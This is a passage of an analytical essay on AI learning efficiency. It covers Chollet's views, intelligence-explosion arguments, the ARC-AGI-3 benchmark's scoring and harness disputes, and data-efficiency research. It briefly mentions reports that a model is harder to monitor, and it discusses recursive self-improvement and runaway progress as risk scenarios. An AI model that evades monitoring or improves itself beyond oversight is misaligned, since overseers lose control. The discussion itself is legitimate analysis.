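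World economic output is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky needs. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, which is exponential growth but far from an explosion. An explosion would require the growth rate itself to rise, which Ord's model expresses as an $r$ above 1. Chollet's history covers only science done by people, so it is weak evidence about research in which the researchers themselves keep getting better at learning.

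Barak also treats the danger of AI as a separate question from its intelligence. He finds the focus on "intelligence" and "consciousness" unhelpful and compares it to explaining the weather by gods. But he sides with "the alarmists" on whether to worry about technology that people cannot fully predict and that could do great harm.

### Chollet's laboratory and his forecasts

Chollet left Google in November 2024 and founded the laboratory Ndea with Knoop. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the system he wants to build as a kind of programmer. It would use deep learning to extract reusable pieces of knowledge from large datasets and keep them in a library. To solve a new problem, it would search for a short program that combines some of those pieces, using deep learning to guide the search. It would add useful new pieces to the library as it found them. Ndea's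 stated purpose is to speed up science by making AI as flexible and inventive as human programmers.

The system in this plan handles unfamiliar problems and keeps what it learns, and the spread of capabilities requires both. Each solved problem can also make later ones easier, which creates a feedback loop. The design alone doesn't determine whether that loop would accelerate, because a growing library can make the search for solutions harder or easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library holds 100 pieces and a typical solution combines five of them in order, which gives ten billion combinations. If the library grows to 1,000 pieces, the number rises to 10¹⁵ and the search becomes much harder. But if the new pieces are larger, so that a solution needs only three, the number falls to one billion and the search becomes easier than it was at the start.

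Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he used to, though how much sooner is uncertain. In August 2025 he shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five. AI Fire's *Francois Chollet just halved the AGI timeline* attributes the change to models beginning to show fluid intelligence, not to their growing size. According to a summary of a March 2026 interview on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he expects significant developments around 2030. That is also five years from August 2025, so it was not a further revision.

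The next change came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than any earlier model. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet had brought his AGI forecast forward, and quoted him as saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. A Hacker News user, replying to a comment by intenex, copied a post by Chollet that contains the same remark. In that post, the remark is about ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet had expected a leading model to saturate in about a year. It took six months. The post gives no date for AGI, so Pixel Magazine may have turned a forecast about a test into one about AGI. Chollet did predict in the post that the speed of progress would surprise many people.

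The significance of the early result depends on why it came early. Chollet's one-year estimate depended on how hard companies worked on this test, and in February he had written that scores would rise fast if they targeted it. Yet when the test came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported him as saying that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. Those two statements are consistent only if targeted training accounts for little of the improvement.

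None of these forecasts shows what Chollet now thinks about acceleration, because someone can expect AGI sooner and still think that progress afterwards will be gradual. According to the MEXC summary, he also expects progress toward AGI to keep accelerating, which seems far from his 2017 view that progress is linear. But the wording is the summarizer's, and progress can speed up because companies spend more money, without any AI improving itself.

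In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet and Knoop reviewed before publication, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and declines to call Astra AGI. It adds that it is exploring how to test for open-ended innovation and for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly. This is a further hint that the foundation thinks recursive self-improvement is possible, since it would otherwise have little reason to look for a test. But it may not expect the improvement to be explosive. In 2017 Chollet thought that self-improving systems were everywhere and denied only that they explode, and a test could record slow improvement as well as fast.

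Chollet has argued in interviews that AGI would be a tool without goals of its own. His formula leaves goals out, so a high score doesn't indicate what a system would try to do. However, ARC-AGI-3 tests goal-setting as one of four abilities. A player has to work out what counts as winning and then pursue it without instructions. Working out the goal of a game is different from having lasting goals of one's own, but a system that chooses its own goals needs less direction than the word "tool" suggests. A malicious user could also do harm with a system that has no goals of its own.

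### Knoop, LeCun and Marcus

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". He was judging whether one system had reached the standard. Neither his judgment nor the foundation's view that faster innovation requires efficient learning settles what would follow if a system did reach it.

In his paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun accepts fast learning but not the goal of a single system that can do everything. If the best systems specialize quickly, each may stay narrow. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who can specialize a system for a new field in a few days can do it for one field after another. Whoever controls the system would then choose the field, whereas in the scenario of open-ended spread, it might be that nobody does.

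Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, comes from a different tradition and has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. At an Axios event in December 2025, he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he thought that they would probably never bring the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could.

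At the end of 2024, he also made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, to be settled at the end of 2027. The tasks, listed in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Because these are separate tasks, an AI could pass the first and still fail the second.

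Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that Astra looked impressive and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, but considered the robustness of this ability the key unknown. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best where a computer can check the answers. He had heard of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called the whole post "very tentative". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus also objected to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, because Huang did not define it.

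Marcus was less confident about what Astra could do and what new dangers it might bring, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it works. He doubted that the world was ready. He noted reports that Astra would be harder to monitor than earlier models, though apparently easier to align, which means getting it to act as its developers intend. In December 2025, when he had a much lower opinion of the available models, he had already said that nobody could really align them. He thinks a system can be dangerous because it generalizes badly, so he never treated weak generalization as evidence of safety. His worry about Astra comes from not knowing how well it generalizes.

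### Building efficient learners and denying acceleration

Chollet's record raises the question of whether someone can consistently believe that learning efficiency is what matters, try to build systems that have it, and deny that it would lead to accelerating progress. The best argument that these positions are consistent appeals to limits on efficiency itself and on other things progress depends on.

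Yudkowsky's coin shows why efficiency has a limit. After $n$ flips, the typical error in an estimate of the coin's bias $p$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a coin with a bias of 73%, that is about three percentage points after 200 flips. To halve the error, a learner needs 800 flips. If the flips are its only source of information, greater intelligence can't reduce that number, because fewer flips don't contain enough information. A system that keeps improving its own learning therefore approaches a minimum amount of experience and then stops gaining. If people need twice the minimum for some skill, no machine can be more than twice as efficient as they are at learning it.

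Progress also depends on experiments, computer chips and other people's decisions. Even a perfect learner has to wait for them, as in the earlier calculation where half of the practice had to happen at real-world speed. Under these conditions, Ndea could fully achieve its aim of speeding up science without causing an intelligence explosion. If science advances by one unit a year and efficient AI raises that to ten, progress would be ten times faster but still linear. Chollet's 2017 essay is therefore compatible with his present work.

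The most serious objection starts from one of Chollet's own explanations for linear progress. He wrote that science slows down partly because each generation of researchers needs more training and ends up in narrower fields. A system that learned quickly, kept what it learned and could be copied would ease both problems. He also held that much of human intelligence lies in external tools, but an efficient learner could build tools too. In one of the foundation's trials, Astra wrote its own search and planning software for each game. If machines could also improve the tools around them, an intelligence explosion would not have to happen inside a single mind.

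Learning efficiency has a limit, but that limit could be far away. Yudkowsky compares people who take comfort in limits to someone who reasons that a supernova is safe because it isn't infinitely hot. People using statistics can already learn about a coin from close to the minimum number of flips. For complicated skills such as running a company or designing a drug, nobody knows how much experience an ideal learner would need, and people might be using many times more.

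Chollet can consistently deny that AI will cause runaway progress, since removing one bottleneck may only expose the next. But he can't easily deny that efficient AI would speed up science, because his laboratory exists to make that happen. The size of the speedup is still disputed, as is whether each advance would lead to faster ones. Even a one-time tenfold increase could be dangerous if laws and safety testing kept their present pace.

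## How efficiently AI now learns unfamiliar tasks: the evidence of ARC-AGI-3

An efficiency-based theory of intelligence offers reassurance about current AI systems only if they learn much less efficiently than people do. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on March 25, 2026, compares the two on games that neither has seen before. The best models scored below 1% at first. In September, GPT-6 Astra finished most levels in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, and by November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%. How much these results weaken the reassurance depends on what the score counts.

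### Games without instructions

Each of the test's 135 games shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. The model has to try moves to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

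Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI system on the 25 public games, counts 183 levels in them.

The designers tried to make stored knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they require only elementary ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with intent. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

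The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves another 55 for its prize competition. Both hidden sets are harder than the public one and differ from it in their mechanics. Scores on the public games mean little by themselves. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

For the human baseline, the foundation brought about 500 members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

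The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

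momom2, a forum user who read the technical paper, accuses the foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones. That is a fair criticism of the slogan "Humans score 100%". But a standard that favors people makes it harder for a model to look good, so it cannot explain why models later passed.

### The scoring rule

The score depends on the number of moves. A move is any input that affects the game, so a model can reason or run calculations for as long as it likes without losing points. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of moves the system makes. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score for the level as

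$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 moves and a system needs 100, it earns 1% for that level, not 10%. Twice the baseline earns 25%. In official runs the 1% case doesn't arise, because the foundation stops a model at five times the baseline to save money. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%. (The paper's text gives 115% as the most a level can earn, while its equation, which squares the capped ratio, allows 132%.)

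For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15. The first term is a cap that keeps very efficient play on early levels from making up for later levels the system didn't finish. The total score is the average over all games.

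Very different players can get almost the same score. One that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with 1.6 times the baseline moves scores 39%. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a system learns 40% as efficiently as a person. Squaring also exaggerates progress. A system that goes from using three times the baseline moves to matching the baseline becomes three times as efficient, but its score rises from 11% to 100%.

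The foundation relaxed the scoring rule on April 14, 2026. Until then, the baseline for each level had been the second-best human player. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so the baseline depended partly on luck. The foundation replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap on efficiency from 1 to 1.15, so that one weak level would no longer keep a strong player below 100%. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no later change to the scoring.

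The median covers only people who completed the level, so on a hard level it may be based on two or three players.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows official scores, which come from hidden games. "Standard" and "Provider Adapter" are ARC Prize's two harnesses. A harness is the software that determines what a model can remember and which tools it can use during a test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
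|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not stated |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
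| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The March figure comes from The Decoder's report at launch. Under the revised rule, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next generation, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores did not rise until July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had time to test that model at only one level of reasoning effort, so its score might have been higher.

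The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't name the harness. Its entry for GPT-6 is the Provider Adapter result, so the scores that follow may come from that harness too. They therefore don't necessarily show an improvement on Astra's 62.7%.

### The dispute over memory

Astra's two scores differ because the model could retain more information in one setup than in the other. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

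OpenAI had raised the issue in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI then switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes long records. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

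The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, a system called Tycho reached 100% on the public games in July. Such results partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

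OpenAI's settings contained no knowledge of the games, though. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test but allowed general settings that every customer can use, while granting that they create "a potential parity issue" between companies. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, and on it the score rises from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they tried and why from one move to the next.

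Poor memory in the official harness also means that the models of early 2026 may have been better learners than their scores suggested. Poor perception may have hidden their ability too. People see a colored picture, while the models receive the grid as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. The foundation disagrees, because a model using the Duke harness solved a game through the same text format. But a harness may help by turning the text into something easier to interpret. If memory or perception held the early models back, learning efficiency rose less than the increase in scores from 0.5% to 99.9% suggests.

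### Fewer moves than people

When ARC Prize designed the test, it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought that even a model that solved a game might need much more exploration than a person. But ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a run at a lower effort setting.

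Programs that search by brute force still use many more moves than people. ARC Prize describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern among leading models, in which a model that understands a game's mechanics generally needs about as few moves as a person. If so, whether a model understands the game at all would explain most of the difference between low and high scores.

The total score does not show how far Astra outperformed the baseline. Because of the cap, a system that uses half the baseline moves on a level gets the same credit as one that uses 87% of them.

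A player uses some moves to find out how the game works and others to carry out the solution, so using half the moves doesn't necessarily mean needing half the experience to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level takes at least 25 moves even for someone who knows it, and that the human baseline is 60. A system that uses 51.7% fewer moves finishes in 29, which is 4 more than the minimum, compared with 35 more for the person. If those extra moves all went into exploration, the system learned the level with about a ninth as much exploration. But if the person understood the game early and then took a roundabout route, the system may have planned better rather than learned faster. ARC Prize's average doesn't separate these two explanations.

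### Is this the efficiency the theory means?

There is a good case that ARC-AGI-3 measures learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. His theory concerns how much skill a system gains from a little experience of an unfamiliar task. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games are new to the player, who can learn about them only by making moves. *ARC Prize 2025* treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. An ARC Prize post on the test's preview links the idea to Chollet's 2019 paper and describes intelligence as the "conversion ratio" between what the environment reveals and what the player does with it.

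Astra's behavior also looks like learning. It recorded each game in its own compact shorthand, including the positions of objects, the lengths of movable parts and the order of its planned moves. In the trial where it wrote its own software, it began a maze game with a pathfinding program and added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which a system that only retrieved stored answers would have little use for.

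Astra's score of 96.7% with the Provider Adapter complicates this picture, because its reasoning effort was set to "none". In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning, 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at maximum effort. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting, which is true of these scores, and good memory seems to make up for a lack of deliberate reasoning.

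But memory alone isn't enough to learn a game, because a player still has to turn remembered moves into a strategy. If Astra does this with little or no step-by-step reasoning, its score fits two explanations. It may be learning directly from the record as it reads it, which would be efficient learning. Or its training may already have given it good habits for games of this kind, in which case it would have acquired much of the skill before playing.

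#### Preparation for the test

Companies had time to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, since the foundation released three games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring, finding rules and correcting mistakes. The article stresses that this is not evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual games.

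Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private test made up of interactive puzzle games, found some support for that suspicion. Opus 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by a much smaller margin on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was statistically tied with those of two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

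Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the weak result might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broad but much smaller. His results seem to fit best with a mixture of general improvement and improvement specific to the format. They concern Opus 5, and no comparable results show the mixture for Astra.

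Scores on the older ARC tests don't settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, where each task is a fixed puzzle, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet may be much better at learning through interaction, or Anthropic may have trained it for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses could also explain part of the gap.

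Even if models were trained heavily on similar games, the results would still be informative, because the hidden games differ from the public ones. Such training must at least have produced habits that work across many small grid games. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether those habits also help a model learn bookkeeping or chemistry.

#### Small, closed worlds

ARC Prize itself emphasizes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, a single trial can settle a question, because a key that moves a block left once will do so again under the same conditions. Much real work is less predictable. A drug that helps one patient may not help the next, so testing it takes many patients, just as estimating a coin's bias takes hundreds of flips.

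The games also show a player when it has completed a level, whereas a system doing unfamiliar work often has to judge its own success. And they require a player to retain what it learns from one level to the next, but not from one game to another. A system could therefore get a perfect score and still lack both of these abilities, which the spread of capabilities requires.

#### Cost and time to think

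Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra was about 27 times as expensive. Counting only finished games narrows the gap. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, each finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, about a tenth of Astra's cost. The difference in energy use is very large, since ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

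The high cost doesn't lower Astra's efficiency under the 2019 formula, which has no term for computing power. But it does affect how soon companies could afford to use such a learner widely, and it suggests that Astra may save moves by thinking more. Human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned money for finishing games, not for saving moves, so they had a reason to try things quickly. A model loses nothing by deliberating before each move. People with the same incentives as the model might have used fewer moves, so the 51.7% figure may exaggerate Astra's advantage as a learner.

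### What a count of moves leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves within a game, and moves measure experience only approximately. The formula counts relevant information once, so walking down a familiar corridor adds nothing to experience, but the test still counts each step as a move.

The more important gap is that the foundation did not measure what players knew before their first move. The designers limited the knowledge that a game requires, but they could not stop players from bringing more. A model that has practiced on a million similar games starts with more of the solution than one that has never seen such a game. People also bring knowledge, in some cases from years of playing video games.

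In an example with invented numbers, priors and experience are measured as fractions of a game's solution. A person starts with 0.3 and gains 0.2 by playing, for a total of 0.5. A model needs half as much experience, 0.1. If it also started with 0.3, its total is 0.4, and at equal generalization difficulty its score is 1.25 times the person's. But if training left it with priors of 0.8, its total is 0.9 and its score is only 0.56 times the person's, or less if the generalization difficulty is also lower. A model that needs half as many moves as a person could therefore be more or less efficient than the person.

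The answer also depends on which system we are measuring. ARC-AGI-3 supports a fairly strong conclusion about the finished model: given adequate memory, Astra can learn small, deterministic games it has never seen in fewer moves than the median successful person. The test provides almost no evidence about the efficiency of the whole process by which OpenAI produced Astra, because OpenAI might have found a better way to learn or might have paid for far more practice.

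The finished model matters more for the debate about risk in one respect, because someone who deploys it on a new task has to supply only the experience it still needs, however much OpenAI used beforehand. The results therefore support the first of the three conclusions, that a system can learn a single new skill fast, but only for skills that resemble these games. They offer only weak support for the second, the spread into domains that developers did not choose, because the developer's preparation could still explain the results. They are not direct evidence of whether progress would accelerate or what a system would do with the skills it acquired.

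Skeptics can no longer say that AI systems always need much more experience than people to master something new. They can still argue that the systems learn quickly only where developers have already given them a great deal of related practice. Testing that claim would require knowing what the training included, and ARC Prize sees only the systems' moves.

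## Learning efficiency in training and after deployment

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves that a finished model makes in a few dozen small games. Most of a model's experience comes during training, and some systems also learn after release. Researchers have clearly reduced the amount of text that small language models need for training. There is much less evidence that AI systems have become better at learning by trial and error or from their work after release.

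### Learning from text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers then measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A more data-efficient method reaches the same loss with less training text.

Compute efficiency is different from data efficiency. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. This 600-fold fall in seven years is partly due to faster chips, and it doesn't show that the model needs less text.

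People need far less language than these models do. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares a 13-year-old, who may have encountered about 100 million words, with Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The paper describes the usual gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of about 150,000, or more than five orders of magnitude. The ratio in words is a little lower because tokens are somewhat shorter than words.

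The comparison is also unfair in both directions. A child sees and handles many of the things that words describe, which a word count leaves out. But Llama 3 also learned about law, programming and many other subjects that most 13-year-olds know little about.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, makes the comparison fairer by giving models a child's amount of text. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction in transformer language models* (2025) equates 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years, and 100 million with what a child hears by about age 12. Entrants can go through the text at most ten times, but they can use as much computing power as they like,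 as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so the contest rewards only data efficiency.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. This is likely because a toddler learns what a ball is by playing with one, while the transcript contains only the word. If so, children's advantage on those subjects comes partly from experience that the transcripts don't capture.

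#### Getting more from the same text

AI companies have a strong reason to use text more efficiently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get with unlimited computing power.

The usual remedies are to repeat the text more often and to build a larger model. Both eventually made the results worse because the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that don't recur elsewhere. Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the standard one. Larger models then always did better, and the trend suggested that an infinitely large model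 would reach a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models, known as ensembling, worked even better, and an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues estimate that combining these methods could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. That estimate is for the limit of infinitely many models of infinite size, which nobody can train. But much of the gain seems usable, because when they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

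*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains how researchers calculate such multipliers. They choose a reference method, fit a curve to show how its loss falls with more data, and read off how much data it would need to match the new method. Suppose the curve is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants. A method that cuts the removable part of the loss to a fraction $q$ then earns a multiplier of $q^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, for example, halving the removable loss counts as a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Large multipliers can therefore come from moderate improvements in prediction, and a weak reference method inflates them.

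The highest overall figure from such work in 2026 comes from *q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) at the research company Q Labs. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, saved a copy after every two passes through the text, and trained most copies partly to imitate the previous one. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on held-back text. With 960 passes in total, the combination reached a loss that nanochat, a standard open-source method, would need about 12.9 times as much data to match. However, an ordinary ensemble had already achieved about 10 times, so most of the gain didn't come from the new techniques. And because Kim and colleagues used a different reference method, the difference between 5.17 and 12.9 doesn't measure a year's progress.

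A direct comparison on the same data gives a clearer picture. It starts from a formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which predicts the loss of a model with $N$ parameters that makes $R$ passes through $U$ tokens of text:

$$L = E + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,(UR)^{-\beta} + c\,N^{\kappa}\,U^{-\gamma\kappa}\,(R-1)^{\delta}$$

The remaining letters are constants fitted to experiments. More passes reduce the third term, because the model gets more training, but they increase the last term, which represents overfitting. That penalty grows faster than the number of passes, and it is worse for large models and small datasets. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that the training method built on this formula reached its best loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations and then got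 worse with more computing. They adjusted the weight decay and learning rate to the size of each training run and added ensembling. With the same 100 million tokens, this gave a loss of 3.27 with the same amount of computing and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

Data efficiency has therefore risen in these experiments, though much of the improvement requires extra computing. It's not obvious how Chollet's formula would count 960 passes through the same text, since rereading counts as experience only where the system missed something earlier. A multiplier that counts only unique text may overstate the data efficiency of these methods.

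The experiments are also tiny by commercial standards, and the models are weak. The best one from Mandal and colleagues answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more data, but they are extrapolating. Even if the full 12.9-fold gain carried over, a model like Llama 3 would still need more than a trillion tokens, over 10,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

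### Learning from trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a reward that depends on how well it did. Its sample efficiency is high if it needs few trials to reach a given level of skill. OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play, was extremely inefficient.

The Atari 100k test allows a system only 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games, or about two hours of play. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, whose median score was 109% of that of human testers who had also practiced for about two hours. A system with no prior training in the games had therefore matched people on this narrow test years before ARC-AGI-3 existed. But it learned each game separately and kept nothing for the next one. Chollet's theory also requires the games to be new to the developers, and researchers had been designing learning methods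 for Atari games for years.

Robots can also learn some movements from very little data. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues used about ten minutes of demonstrations to teach a two-armed robot tasks such as slotting a battery into place, with a success rate of 80–90%. A demonstration shows the robot every movement, so it provides far more information than a reward. The robot also needed new demonstrations for each task.

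Language models that work as agents face a harder problem, because one attempt at a task can take hours and end in a single verdict. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in that verdict, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If the system succeeds only 1% of the time, it is about 0.08 bits.

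*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on realistic professional assignments. In a run with one submission per assignment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used 381 million tokens. Its pass rates imply that it reached 349 assignments, so it used about 1.1 million tokens for each pass-or-fail verdict. It passed 72% of them, so each verdict carried about 0.85 bits of information on average. The model's parameters stayed fixed during the test, but a company that used these assignments for reinforcement learning, with the verdict as the only reward, would get very little information for the tokens it used.

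Chollet's formula measures learning efficiency by information, not by the number of trials. A system that gets only one bit of information from each attempt could therefore need thousands of attempts and still be efficient, if it makes full use of each bit. People need fewer attempts partly because they also learn from what they notice during each one.

Better feedback can reduce the number of trials a model needs to acquire a skill, even if the model hasn't become a better learner. The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* have an average of 27 grading criteria each, and a developer who rewarded each criterion separately would give the model more feedback on every attempt. AI companies rarely publish how many trials their models need, so outsiders can't tell whether that number is falling or why.

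### Learning on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* describes one step of continual learning as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $s$ is everything the system stores outside them, $e$ is new experience, and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into changes. A system can learn in three main ways:

- **Context.** The harness keeps the record of earlier work in the text that the model reads while it works. This lasts only as long as the record fits.
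- **Notes.** The system writes down lessons or instructions for later use, which can last as long as the harness stores them.
- **Weight updates.** Training on the new experience changes the parameters themselves, with the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

The benchmarks below test only learning from context and notes. *EvaLearn* (2025), an early example, has models solve related problems one after another and uses five metrics to measure how well and how efficiently they learn.

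#### How much experience helps

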